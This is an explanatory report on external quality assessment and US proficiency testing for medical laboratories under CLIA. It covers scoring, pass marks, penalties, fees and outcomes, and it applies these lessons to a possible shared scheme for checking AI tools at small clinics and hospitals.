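# Shared external quality assessment for smaller organisations that deploy AI

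## How external quality assessment works, and why small deployers might need it

In external quality assessment (EQA), an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories, collects their answers, and tells each laboratory how far its answer was from the correct one. Medical laboratories have used such schemes for more than half a century. Like laboratories, clinics and small hospitals that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce results that matter to patients, but many have no independent way to check whether those results are right. These organisations are deployers, meaning that they use an AI system in their own work, as distinct from the developer that built it. A shared scheme would let them split the cost of checking their results.

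The laboratory schemes grew out of surveys that sent identical material to different laboratories and compared their results. *Behind the scenes of EQA*, a series of five papers (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025), traces the first published surveys of blood chemistry to the United States in the late 1940s and Britain in the early 1950s. Results differed two- to fourfold, even when the sample was only the pure substance dissolved in water, and differences in method did not explain the disagreement. Laboratories responded by adopting internal quality control from manufacturing, running their own checks to decide whether a day's results were fit to release. But these checks could not show whether a laboratory agreed with others, and by the early 1970s several countries had national EQA schemes. Most of the 33 countries that the series surveys now require laboratories to take part. In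 the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require it.

Americans tend to say proficiency testing (PT) where Europeans say EQA. Some professional bodies reserve PT for testing that serves a regulator and EQA for testing meant to teach, though in practice people mix the terms. Here PT means the most common form of EQA, in which sites analyse samples without knowing their values and receive a score. EQA can also include visits and advice.

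### One round, from sample to correction

In the second paper of the series, Buchta and colleagues describe how the organiser starts a round by choosing or making samples that resemble patients' samples and cover both normal and abnormal values. The contents of every vial must be identical and stay stable in the post, because otherwise differences between laboratories' results might only reflect differences between vials. The organiser then sends the samples out at about the same time, with storage instructions and a deadline.

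The laboratory staff who do the routine work should handle the test sample as they would a patient's, but not all of them do. Laudus, Nijs and colleagues (2022), in *The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing*, call this a missed opportunity, because a laboratory that gives the test sample special care learns nothing about its routine work. The organiser of an ordinary scheme can do little except ask laboratories to treat the sample like any other.

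The organiser compares each laboratory's result with the assigned value, the answer that the scheme treats as correct. This value can come from a reference method (a measuring procedure of the highest accuracy), from a group of expert laboratories, or from the consensus of all participants. Comparison with a consensus tells a laboratory only whether it agrees with the others, so if they all err in the same direction, nobody will notice. A scheme for AI would soon have this problem. If forty of fifty clinics use the same product, their consensus is mostly that product's output, errors included. The assigned value would have to come from somewhere else, such as a panel of specialists or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed.

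For results that are numbers, the usual score is the z-score. LabRulez, a trade portal that summarises a guide from the analytical chemists' network Eurachem, gives it as the participant's deviation from the assigned value divided by a standard deviation:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X the assigned value, and σ the standard deviation the organiser has chosen for judging performance. Suppose a blood glucose sample has an assigned value of 6.0 millimoles per litre and σ is 0.3. A laboratory that reports 6.3 scores (6.3 − 6.0)/0.3 = 1, and one that reports 6.9 scores 3. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction requires action.

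The choice of σ can decide whether a laboratory passes. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the laboratory that reported 6.9 would score 1.8 and pass. The organiser can set σ according to how much error patients can tolerate, or take it from the scatter of the participants' results. A drawback of the second method is that passing becomes easier as the field as a whole gets worse. Many AI tools return a category ("suspicious", "not suspicious") rather than a number. For those, a scheme would count right and wrong answers over a set of cases, and the pass mark would take the place of σ.

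Each participant then gets a report with its result, the assigned value and the limits of acceptable performance, often with expert comments on likely causes of error. Buchta and colleagues write that large laboratories want detailed statistics, but sites that test at the bedside or in a doctor's surgery, often with no scientist on staff, may be best served by a very plain report about their own results.

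A laboratory that fails a round is responsible for correcting the problem. It first rules out a typing error, then looks for the underlying cause, decides whether to stop testing in the meantime, and works out whether it needs to recheck patients tested since its last good round. The organiser can help by comparing results across sites. If only one site fails, the likely causes are handling, the operator or the reporting of the result. If many users of the same instrument fail together, the likely causes are the instrument, a batch of chemicals or the test material. This comparison is probably the best argument for sharing a scheme, because a laboratory could not make it from its own results.

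### Test material that behaves like the real thing

The test material can be at fault, because a sample that looks right to a chemist may give wrong results in a machine. Laboratory scientists want the material to have a property called commutability. In the third paper of the series, Buchta and colleagues define this, in essence, as giving the same result as a patient's sample of the same concentration on every measuring method that the scheme compares. Freezing, freeze-drying, preservatives and added chemicals can all destroy commutability.

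Portable glucose meters, for example, are built for fresh blood, which keeps badly, so organisers often send out an artificial fluid instead. When researchers used fresh whole blood, different types of meter agreed much better with one another. At least some of the earlier disagreement had therefore come from the fluid, and a scheme that relied on it could have marked good meters as faulty. The same material can also be commutable for one pair of methods and not for another, and organisers cannot predict which. Laboratories have not finished solving this problem, which matters to anyone who wants to copy their model. Work on commutability in EQA is only beginning, and most of it is in clinical chemistry.

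For AI, the counterpart is a test case that resembles the deployer's real cases closely enough for the system to treat it the same way. EQA organisers already send out digital images and data sets as samples, which avoids some of the laboratory's problems because every copy of a file is identical and survives the journey. Making a case similar enough is harder. A useful case for a particular clinic would come from the same kind of scanner, or from records with the same gaps and local abbreviations. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI. One of them, a computer scientist, said that models fail to identify the same condition reliably when the scanner changes. A tool might therefore pass a test on clean images from a teaching hospital but do badly on a clinic's own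 images, or fail the test but work well at the clinic, just as a good meter could fail on the artificial fluid.

### The product, the installation and the procedures

Suppose a rural clinic has bought an AI tool to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays when no radiologist is on duty. Someone could check three things about the tool, and passing any two of these checks would be little evidence that it would pass the third.

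The product itself may be weak. For example, it may miss small lung collapses in every clinic that uses it. The clinic could install it exactly as the manual instructs and write excellent procedures, and patients would still go home with collapsed lungs. Product testing, in which a central body tests the tool once on behalf of everyone who might buy it, would find this problem.

Alternatively, the product may be sound but the installation at fault. The clinic's old portable X-ray machine might export images with unusual contrast, or someone might have set the alarm threshold so high that only the most obvious cases trigger it. The central test was accurate and the procedures are in order, but the tool does not work in this clinic. Only a site assessment, which puts test cases through the clinic's own equipment and settings, would reveal that.

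Finally, the product and the installation may be good while the organisation around them fails. For example, the tool might flag a collapsed lung at two in the morning when nobody is responsible for checking its flags, or the vendor might send a new version and nobody repeats the checks. Process certification, a judgement that an organisation has suitable policies and procedures, addresses such failures. It does not measure how often the tool errs, so a clinic with a weak product or a bad installation could hold a valid certificate.

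Faults in installations do occur. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues had worked in a medical institution where the laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Another, a legal and policy expert, said that developers usually watch how well an AI model works at a large academic health system but have no idea how it does at a community care centre in southern Idaho, where the expert expected it to break without anyone noticing. Interviews with 21 experts cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that people nearly always discover them by chance.

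Small sites also see too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy reliably. Suppose the clinic sees twenty collapsed lungs in a year, and the tool catches 80% of them on average. In about one year in five, it will catch eighteen or more by luck and look like a tool that catches 90%. Even with careful, honest records, the clinic could not tell the two apart. A shared scheme could supply far more cases with known answers, including rare ones that a small clinic might not see in a decade.

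### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of American hospitals. In the journal *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025), the university's account of the study, reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deterioration. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning different performance for different groups of patients. Healthcare Dive adds that hospitals were more likely to run such tests on local data if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Nong worries that poorer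 and rural hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that developers may have designed around quite different patients.

A year later the average had improved. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the 2024 survey for the federal office that oversees health information technology. The share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% (by their count) to 71% for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. Their headline figure of 82% for accuracy also counts hospitals that had tested only some or a few models, and a further 15% did not know.

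The averages hide a wide spread. The breakdown by type of hospital, which matches the stricter measure, looks like this for 2024:

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested bias | Evaluated or monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
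| All except critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a hospital system matters more than size. Small hospitals trail large ones by 9 percentage points on accuracy, while independent hospitals trail system members by 35. The gap between independent hospitals and system members was 22 points in 2023, and it widened because system members improved and independent hospitals did not. This may be because small hospitals in a system can use the system's specialists. If so, a shared scheme would give independent hospitals access to expertise that system members already have.

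The 76% is a generous estimate of how many hospitals have had their own installation checked, because the survey question covered evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital in a large system could truthfully answer yes when only a sister hospital had done the test. The answers are also self-reported, usually by the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems, and the survey did not measure the quality of the tests. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and outside any system. Statistical weighting corrects for those traits, but not for unmeasured ones, such as having nobody with time to fill in surveys.

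Hospitals also tend to do either all of the checking or none of it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 data to examine whether hospitals tested their predictive AI for accuracy, tested it for bias, and monitored it after installation. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 46.7% did all three for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of them that consistently. Of the latter, 28% had already connected generative AI to their patient records.

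Generative AI has since spread much faster than published data on how hospitals check it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recordings of consultations. Counting only tools connected to the patient record, generative AI use rose from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but they showed no significant lag in generative AI once the analysis allowed for other characteristics. The 2025 questionnaire (AHA, 2025) included questions about testing generative AI on local data, but Richwine and colleagues analyse only adoption, so the 2024 figures remain the best guide to which hospitals check their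 AI.

Money is part of the explanation. Advisory Board (2025), a health-care consultancy, reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book. The median small hospital planned to spend 2.3% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% in large systems. Four in five respondents said that without formal governance they found vendors' claims hard to verify. This small commercial survey deserves less trust than the national one, but its findings are consistent with it.

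These surveys show that many deployers, especially independent hospitals, do not consistently check the AI they have installed. None of the surveys measured harm to patients. Evidence on whether a shared scheme would help has to come from schemes that have already been run, in laboratories and elsewhere, and from the first attempts to test AI for many users at once.

### What to ask of any scheme

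The first of three questions that apply to every such case is what the checking detected or improved. Higher scores help patients only if they come from better laboratory work, and a laboratory can also raise its scores just by getting better at the tests.

Control also matters, because somebody has to choose the samples, set the pass mark and decide who sees the results. In some countries only the laboratory learns that it failed, and in others the authorities learn too. Some organisers also have other powers over laboratories. Laudus and colleagues point out that the College of American Pathologists, for example, both runs EQA schemes and gives laboratories official recognition.

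Organisers of EQA include government agencies, professional associations and commercial companies, and their funding comes from participants' fees, grants, course income and sometimes direct state support. Buchta and colleagues note that a shortage of money can leave an organiser unable to supply commutable samples or reference values, so the scheme continues with a weaker test. Funding can also lead to capture, in which a scheme comes to serve the interests of those it checks or those who fund it. An organiser that depends on fees from the sites it examines has a reason not to fail them, at least where they can switch to another organiser. Small deployers can afford the least, so someone else would probably have to cover part of the bill. If the developer of the AI system does so, the scheme will have a funder with an interest in the result.

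## The US law that makes laboratories take proficiency tests

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in October 1988, after a series of scandals about careless laboratories. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces the law to negligent practices in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the concern was about cytology laboratories, where staff look for abnormal cells under a microscope. Some of these laboratories had missed signs of disease on Pap tests, which screen women for cervical cancer. Regulations in 1992 limited the workload of staff who read these slides. They also extended federal rules to nearly every site that tests patients' samples, including doctors' offices.

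The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers CLIA. The requirements for a site depend on how hard its tests are to get right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts tests into waived, moderately complex and highly complex. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Fees* (2023) describes waived tests as simple ones with an insignificant risk of a wrong result, such as a urine dipstick for pregnancy. A site that does only these needs little more than a certificate of waiver. A separate certificate covers a few examinations that doctors do themselves with a microscope. Any site that does other moderately or highly complex tests must meet the full standards.

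Every laboratory has a director, who is responsible for all testing under its certificate, including work that staff do remotely (*CMS Soon Ending COVID Flexibilities for Clinical Labs*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee). Clinics that use AI often have nobody in this position, which Owens and colleagues call a "responsibility vacuum". CMS has proposed that scientists with doctorates should no longer need board certification to direct laboratories that do highly complex tests, but the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine opposes the change (ADLM 2026).

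Laboratories under the full standards can choose who inspects them. State agencies inspect some every two years for CMS, and private accrediting organisations inspect the others. CMS also has about 5% of the accredited laboratories inspected each year, to check whether the private inspections match its own. Inspectors can still miss serious faults, as they did at a Baltimore hospital in the early 2000s, but they have little discretion about PT. *Mandatory Citations*, guidance from the accrediting organisation ACHC, lists four faults that an inspector must always record, even if no patient was at risk. Three of them are failing to enrol in PT, sending PT samples to another laboratory, and repeatedly failing PT.

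### The test and the pass mark

About 36,000 laboratories had to enrol in proficiency testing in January 2020, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). Each laboratory signs up with a programme that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has approved, and the programme, not the government, sends out the samples. A laboratory can move to another programme after a full calendar year.

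Laboratories have to take proficiency tests only for the medical tests on a federal list, which includes common tests such as glucose, cholesterol and HIV. For any other test, the laboratory must check its own accuracy at least twice a year. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a guide for laboratories, suggests splitting a patient's sample with another laboratory and comparing the results.

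Under the regulations in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, the programme must send at least five samples three times a year for most listed tests. It compares each laboratory's answer with the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. If neither group reaches 80% agreement, the programme does not grade the sample, and laboratories receive what CMS calls an artificial score of 100%. An AI scheme that copied this rule would drop the X-rays on which radiologists disagree, which may be where a clinic most needs to know how its tool behaves.

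For results that are numbers, the programme also needs to know how far from the target value a laboratory may be. Regulators set most of these limits in advance instead of taking them from the scatter of the participants' results. The limits in force since January 2025 include these:

| Test | Permitted distance from the target value |
|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 4% |
| Haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) | 8% |
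| Glucose | 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater |
| Total cholesterol | 10% |
| Potassium | 0.3 mmol/L |
| Oestradiol | 30% |

For a glucose sample with a target value of 6.0 millimoles per litre, answers from about 5.5 to 6.5 would thus pass. Many of the limits are tighter than those of 1992. The old haemoglobin limit was 7%, so a laboratory whose results were consistently 5% too high would have passed in 2024 and failed in 2025 without changing how it worked.

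The usual pass mark is 80%, or four acceptable answers out of five. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires 100% for the main exceptions, which are blood grouping and two other checks that help prevent dangerous transfusions. A laboratory that misses the deadline scores zero.

The system for Pap tests examines people instead of laboratories. Everyone who reads the slides must take a ten-slide test at least once a year and score 90%. After a second failure, a colleague must re-examine that person's slides. After a third, the person must stop reading slides until they complete 35 hours of further education and pass another test.

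### What happens to a laboratory that fails

Failing one event is "unsatisfactory" performance. The laboratory must find the cause, correct it, and review patients' results from the same period. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, is "unsuccessful" performance, and the authorities intervene.

The State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)* describes how the state follows up on test scores. An inspector reviews the scores without visiting and sends the laboratory a list of deficiencies. The laboratory has ten days to reply with a plan and proof that it has retrained staff or obtained technical help. If it fails three testing events in a row, or three out of five, the state refers the case to CMS, which can order the laboratory to stop doing the test. A laboratory under such an order must pass two events in a row before it can resume, and may lose its payments from the public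 insurance programmes for six months. Each year CMS also publishes a list, such as the *2025 Laboratory Registry*, of sanctioned laboratories and the reasons they were sanctioned.

This gives a laboratory time to improve, but it is slow. Events are about four months apart, so a laboratory that fails every time will have given patients doubtful results for at least eight months before Tennessee refers it to CMS. The first remedy is help and retraining, which would probably also suit small clinics with AI tools, since many would not know how to correct a fault on their own.

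### What five samples can reveal

Five samples are few, and a poor laboratory can pass by luck. Suppose a laboratory gets each sample wrong with probability e, and an error on one sample makes an error on the next no more likely. It passes if it makes no errors or exactly one:

P(pass) = (1 − e)⁵ + 5e(1 − e)⁴

With an error rate of 10%, this is 0.59 + 0.33, or about 92%. If f is the chance of failing one event, the chance of failing at least two out of three is 3f²(1 − f) + f³. The results for several error rates are:

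| Error rate | Passes one event | Fails at least two of three events |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 92% | 2% |
| 20% | 74% | 17% |
| 30% | 53% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% | 91% |

A laboratory that gets three results in ten wrong is more likely than not to avoid an "unsuccessful" verdict over a year of testing. Under this rule, good laboratories rarely receive that verdict through bad luck, but few mediocre ones receive it either.

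The table is too pessimistic about constant errors, which PT is good at finding. If an instrument reads every glucose sample 10% too high, all its results will fall outside the 8% limit, and the laboratory will fail the whole event at once. A laboratory that does many tests also has more chances of failing one. With twenty listed tests and a 10% error rate on each, it has about a one-in-three chance of an "unsuccessful" verdict on at least one, if the tests fail independently.

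Other faults can go undetected however many testing events are held. Suppose the rural clinic's tool misses every small lung collapse because its alarm threshold is too high. If each event contains one small collapse and four easy cases, the tool scores 80% and passes every time. To detect the fault, the organiser would have to include more of the difficult cases or set a separate pass mark for them.

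A larger test would separate good sites from bad ones much better. With fifty samples and the same 80% pass mark, a site with a 10% error rate would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a 30% error rate only about 8%. A laboratory programme would have to make and post ten times as many vials, whereas an AI scheme could copy files for almost nothing, though it would still need to pay experts to establish the right answers.

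The federal rule also lets laboratories leave some instruments and sites out of each PT event. A laboratory with two instruments for the same test only has to run PT samples on the main one. Some laboratories run several sites under one certificate and rotate the events among them. With three sites, each would test five samples a year, and a fault at one could go unnoticed for months. This would be a serious gap for an AI tool, whose errors may depend on the scanner at each site.

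### Sending the samples elsewhere

CLIA forbids laboratories from sending their PT samples to another laboratory for testing, which is called PT referral. Otherwise, a laboratory that doubted its own answer could report a better laboratory's result instead. Staff also may not discuss their results with another laboratory before the reporting deadline. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's PT sample must not test it and must report the sender.

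Honest laboratories can break the rule too. They have to treat PT samples like patients' samples, and many routinely send a patient's sample elsewhere for a second test when, for example, the first is positive for HIV. Doing the same with a PT sample counts as a referral. CMS therefore tells laboratories to train their staff to stop before sending a PT sample out and mark on the form that they would refer it.

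Originally, if the government found that a laboratory had intentionally referred a sample, it had to revoke the laboratory's certificate for at least a year, and the owner could not own or run any laboratory for two years. A hospital could lose its laboratory because an employee had followed the usual routine. In 2012 Congress passed the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act, which made revocation optional and allowed lighter penalties. CMS now sorts cases into three categories by severity and extent. In the worst cases, a laboratory can still lose its certificate, and its director and owner can be barred from owning or running any laboratory for two years. Lesser cases may end with a fine or a correction plan.

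An AI scheme would need a similar ban, which would be harder to enforce. A clinic could send a test image to a specialist or run it through a different AI system in seconds, and no one would receive a parcel they could report. The ban would also need to allow for innocent mistakes, because some clinics normally have a specialist review whatever their tool flags.

### Who pays

Laboratories pay for nearly all of this. By law, the CLIA programme has to cover its costs from fees. It was heading for a shortfall in 2023, so CMS raised fees by 18% on top of inflation. CMS expected the increase and some new charges to bring in about $24.4 million a year.

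The amounts depend mainly on how many tests a laboratory does. These come from CMS's *CLIA Certificate Fee Schedule* (2024), which Wyoming's health department still had on its website in September 2026:

| Laboratory | Certificate, for two years | Average inspection fee |
|---|---|---|
| Waived tests only | $248 | none |
| Up to 2,000 tests a year | $223 | $446 |
| 2,001–10,000 tests, up to three specialties | $223 | $1,477 |
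| 25,001–50,000 tests | $966 | $3,325 |
| 100,001–500,000 tests | $3,032 | $4,618 |
| 1,000,001–1,500,000 tests | $11,801 | $5,459 |

The smallest laboratories pay the least in total but the most per test. A laboratory that does 2,000 tests a year pays $669 over two years, or about 17 cents a test. One that does 500,000 pays $7,650, which is less than a cent a test. Accredited laboratories pay the same for the certificate but only 5% of the inspection fee, and they pay their private inspectors separately. A laboratory that repeatedly fails proficiency tests also pays for the time officials spend reviewing its scores, at an average rate of $111.81 an hour in 2024.

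These fees do not include the PT samples, which each laboratory buys from its programme. This creates a risk of capture, because a laboratory that dislikes its results can eventually change programmes. However, the federal rules leave a programme little room to be lenient, because they fix the pass mark, the minimum number of samples and most of the limits. A programme could still choose easy samples, but in microbiology it must describe its planned samples to HHS at least six months before the year begins, which gives officials a chance to object.

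### Who advises the regulator

From 1992, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) also gave the government outside advice on these rules. The last call for nominations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CDC (2024), described a committee of up to 20 members from different kinds of laboratory and medical practice, including one who represented consumers.

CLIAC had begun to consider AI. Its *CLIA Regulations Assessment Workgroup Meeting Summary Report* (2022) discusses how an algorithm's performance can change as the patient population changes. The workgroup wanted laboratories to verify an algorithm when they introduce it, and to have a way of telling when they need to verify it again on their own patients. It also called for PT of algorithms that laboratories develop themselves.

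The committee was closed before it could finish this work. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to close advisory committees that they considered unnecessary and that no statute required. In May the American Society for Clinical Pathology was already protesting against the end of CLIAC (ASCP, 2025). CAP's *CLIAC shutdown* reports that members were officially told only on 12 June that the committee had ceased to exist on 31 March. By the end of June, 27 organisations had signed a letter asking the health secretary to bring it back.

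In July 2026, CMS and the CDC asked the public for comments on updating the 1992 rules. *Federal Agencies Seek Input Updating Clinical Laboratory Regulations*, a report in the trade magazine CLP, lists AI among the subjects. In its reply, the Association for Molecular Pathology praised the present system and urged CMS to keep it flexible (AMP, 2026). The association's members work in the laboratories that the rules govern, so they have an interest in the outcome. Anyone can submit written comments, but these do not replace a standing group whose members can question one another and return to a subject as technology changes.

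### The sites that the rule leaves out

Most American testing sites do not have to take proficiency tests. Figures presented by CMS show that 255,549 of 299,578 laboratories (85%) had certificates of waiver in November 2024, excluding New York and Washington, which run their own programmes. The share has grown, from 63% in CMS's *CLIA Labs by Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2008) to 80% in CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023). The share of all tests that is exempt from PT may be much smaller than the share of sites, since a single large laboratory can do more than a million tests a year.

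The exemption rests on the idea that almost anyone can safely use a simple enough test, so nobody needs to check each site. But a reliable test strip can still give wrong results if a clinic keeps it in a hot cupboard or a nurse reads it too early. Officials usually inspect these sites only after a complaint. A site can join a PT programme voluntarily, but it then becomes subject to the referral rules and their penalties, which may discourage some from joining.

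An AI scheme with a similar exemption would probably lose many of the deployers it was meant to help. Developers would have good reason to present their products as simple and low-risk, and small clinics to buy products that spared them the tests. An AI tool also seems less suited to an exemption than a dipstick, because its performance depends more on the installation.

Small size alone does not prevent compulsory PT. CMS's *Compliance Laboratories by Certification Schedule (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023) covers the 15,561 laboratories that held certificates of compliance in May 2023. Of these, 37% did no more than 2,000 tests a year, or about eight per working day, and about 60% were in doctors' offices. Small laboratories must meet the same pass mark as a large hospital for every listed test they offer.

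## What proficiency testing did for American doctors' offices

From January 1994, American laboratories that routinely did any of the listed tests had to take part in proficiency testing. Thousands of these laboratories were in doctors' offices. Earlier federal rules had covered only 11% of the laboratories on the government's register. The change is therefore a rough natural experiment in how a compulsory scheme affects small sites.

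It is rough because PT arrived together with inspections, staffing rules and quality control requirements, and no comparable group of offices was exempt from the law. Some offices were also doing PT already. Born and Thran (1998), in *The Influence of CLIA '88 on Physician Office Laboratories*, analysed a survey of 797 primary-care practices that had done their own laboratory tests in 1991, and found that 36% of them were doing PT at that time.

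### The first year's scores

The CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (1996) analysed about 1.2 million scores from 1994, covering 17,058 laboratories in the seven largest PT programmes. It sorted the laboratories into three groups: hospitals and independent laboratories, doctors' offices, and other sites such as community clinics, dialysis centres and surgery centres. The first group had been under federal rules before, while the other two were mostly new to them.

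| Type of laboratory | Share of the sample | Satisfactory results | Failure rates on ten common tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and independent laboratories | 43% | 97% | 1.2–5.3% |
| Doctors' offices | 36% | 89% | 4.1–15.9% |
| Other newly regulated sites | 21% | 94% | 2.1–11.6% |

Doctors' offices did worse than hospitals and independent laboratories on all twenty tests that offices perform most often. An office's odds of failing were 2.4 times as high as theirs for HDL cholesterol, 3.8 times for glucose and 6 times for haemoglobin.

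Doctors' offices and hospitals probably differed less in accuracy than in how often they failed. If errors on an event's five samples are independent, a laboratory that fails 11% of events gets about 12% of its samples wrong, and one that fails 3% gets about 6% wrong. On that assumption, doctors' offices made about twice as many errors as hospitals, although they failed nearly four times as often.

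Two years later, *Variation in Proficiency Testing Performance by Testing Site* (Stull, Hearn and colleagues, 1998) reported the same scores in the medical journal JAMA, so it does not independently confirm the earlier finding. It put doctors' offices and all the other newly regulated sites into one group. That group had 91% satisfactory results, against 97% for hospitals and independent laboratories, and its odds of failing were 2.89 times as high. The pooled figure overstates how well doctors' offices did, because the other new sites raised the average.

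The CDC thought the new sites might have lacked either laboratory expertise or experience with proficiency testing, but the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. A laboratory may also fail a testing event because someone copied the result incorrectly. The sample did not include laboratories that had chosen a private accreditor.

*Proficiency Testing 1995-2000* (Ehrmeyer and Laessig, 1995) reports that 29% of doctors' offices in California's programme failed two out of three events for at least one test in the first year. In Wisconsin, 15% of offices failed the cholesterol test in the first event of 1994 and 12% in the second, but only about 3% failed both. Ehrmeyer and Laessig conclude that most laboratories with a problem had corrected it by the second event.

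Luck could explain much of this result. If failures had been entirely random, 15% of 12%, or 1.8%, of offices would have failed both events even if nobody had corrected anything. About one in five offices that failed the first event also failed the second, compared with about one in ten of those that passed the first. A failure was therefore a sign of a weaker laboratory, but many offices that failed were probably mediocre ones that had a bad round and then a better one. The organiser of an AI scheme could make the same mistake by counting every clinic that passes after a failure as one the scheme has helped.

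### Ten years of rising scores

The best figures for small sites come from the American Proficiency Institute, which sells PT to doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals with fewer than 200 beds. Edson (2005), in *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*, compared its customers' failure rates in 1994 and 2004:

| Test | Failed in 1994 | Failed in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Urine culture, bacteria present | 35% | 7.3% |
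| Gonorrhoea culture, bacteria present | over 23% | 6% |
| Throat culture, bacteria present | nearly 15% | under 3% |
| Rapid test for strep throat | 10% | about 1% |
| Cholesterol | nearly 19% | 3.2% |

Failure rates also fell for glucose, potassium, haemoglobin and the other tests Edson examined. Edson worked for the institute, which benefits if PT looks useful, but the falls are too large to dismiss. The main weakness is that the institute's customers in 2004 may not have been the same ones as in 1994.

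The government's early figures are harder to believe. CMS reported that 69.4% of scores were free of failures in 1995 and 87.4% in 1996. Laboratories can hardly have improved that much in one year, and the 1995 figure does not fit the CDC's finding that even doctors' offices passed 89% of events in 1994. A change in how CMS collected or counted the scores seems more likely. The share of laboratories enrolled in proficiency testing, as the law required, also rose from 89.6% in 1995 to 93.2% in 1996.

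In the next period, 1999 to 2003, PT performance worsened in hospitals and improved in doctors' offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the share of laboratories with "unsuccessful" PT performance in *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006). The share rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among laboratories that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspects, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those that the Joint Commission inspects. Both groups are mostly in hospitals. The share fell among laboratories under state agencies and COLA, an accreditor that mainly serves doctors' offices.

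GAO concluded that quality might not have improved in hospitals, and doubted that the fall in doctors' offices was real, because many offices had switched to waived tests and no longer took part in proficiency testing (PT). The share of American laboratories subject to PT dropped from about 30% in 1998 to about 19% in 2005, though some of this was probably due to new sites that had only ever done waived tests.

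Compulsory PT does not always raise scores. A 1967 law had already imposed it on laboratories that accepted samples from other states. The National Bureau of Standards studied their results in the early 1970s and found "few indications of meaningful changes" in average performance since they had joined. These laboratories may have had less room to improve than the doctors' offices of 1994. In 2012, long after PT had become routine, unsuccessful PT was the second most common serious fault that CMS recorded at the laboratories it inspected, according to *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, an article in the trade magazine MLO.

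### Why the scores rose

One possibility is that laboratories got better at taking the tests. PT samples often come as a dried powder that staff must dissolve, with unfamiliar labels and a separate form for the results. A technician who has done this six times will make fewer slips than one doing it for the first time, but patients don't benefit from that. Staff can also take more care over a PT sample than over a patient's, and researchers have measured the effect by disguising some PT samples as patients' samples.

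*Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) describes an analysis of CAP's programmes that partly fits this explanation. Laboratories improved most in their first three or four years, as they would if they were learning the routine. Their error rates kept falling after that, but more slowly, which suggests that something else was also improving.

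Weak sites also stopped testing. In the survey Born and Thran analysed, 54.8% of practices had given up some of their testing by 1995 because of the new law, and another 9.4% had given up all of it. Doctors who practised alone were more than twice as likely to stop altogether as those in groups with several specialties (12.2% against 5.2%). The practices were responding to the whole law, including its fees and paperwork, so PT was only part of the reason. Many probably stopped before the first compulsory scores arrived. If so, even the 1994 results leave out some of the weakest sites.

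The average failure rate can fall a great deal when weak offices leave. Suppose that 80 of 100 offices fail 4% of their events and the other 20 fail 40%. Together they fail about 11%, as doctors' offices did in 1994. If the 20 weak offices stop testing, the rate drops to 4%, even though no office has improved. Nobody knows how much of the real fall happened this way, because the published figures do not cover the same set of offices each year.

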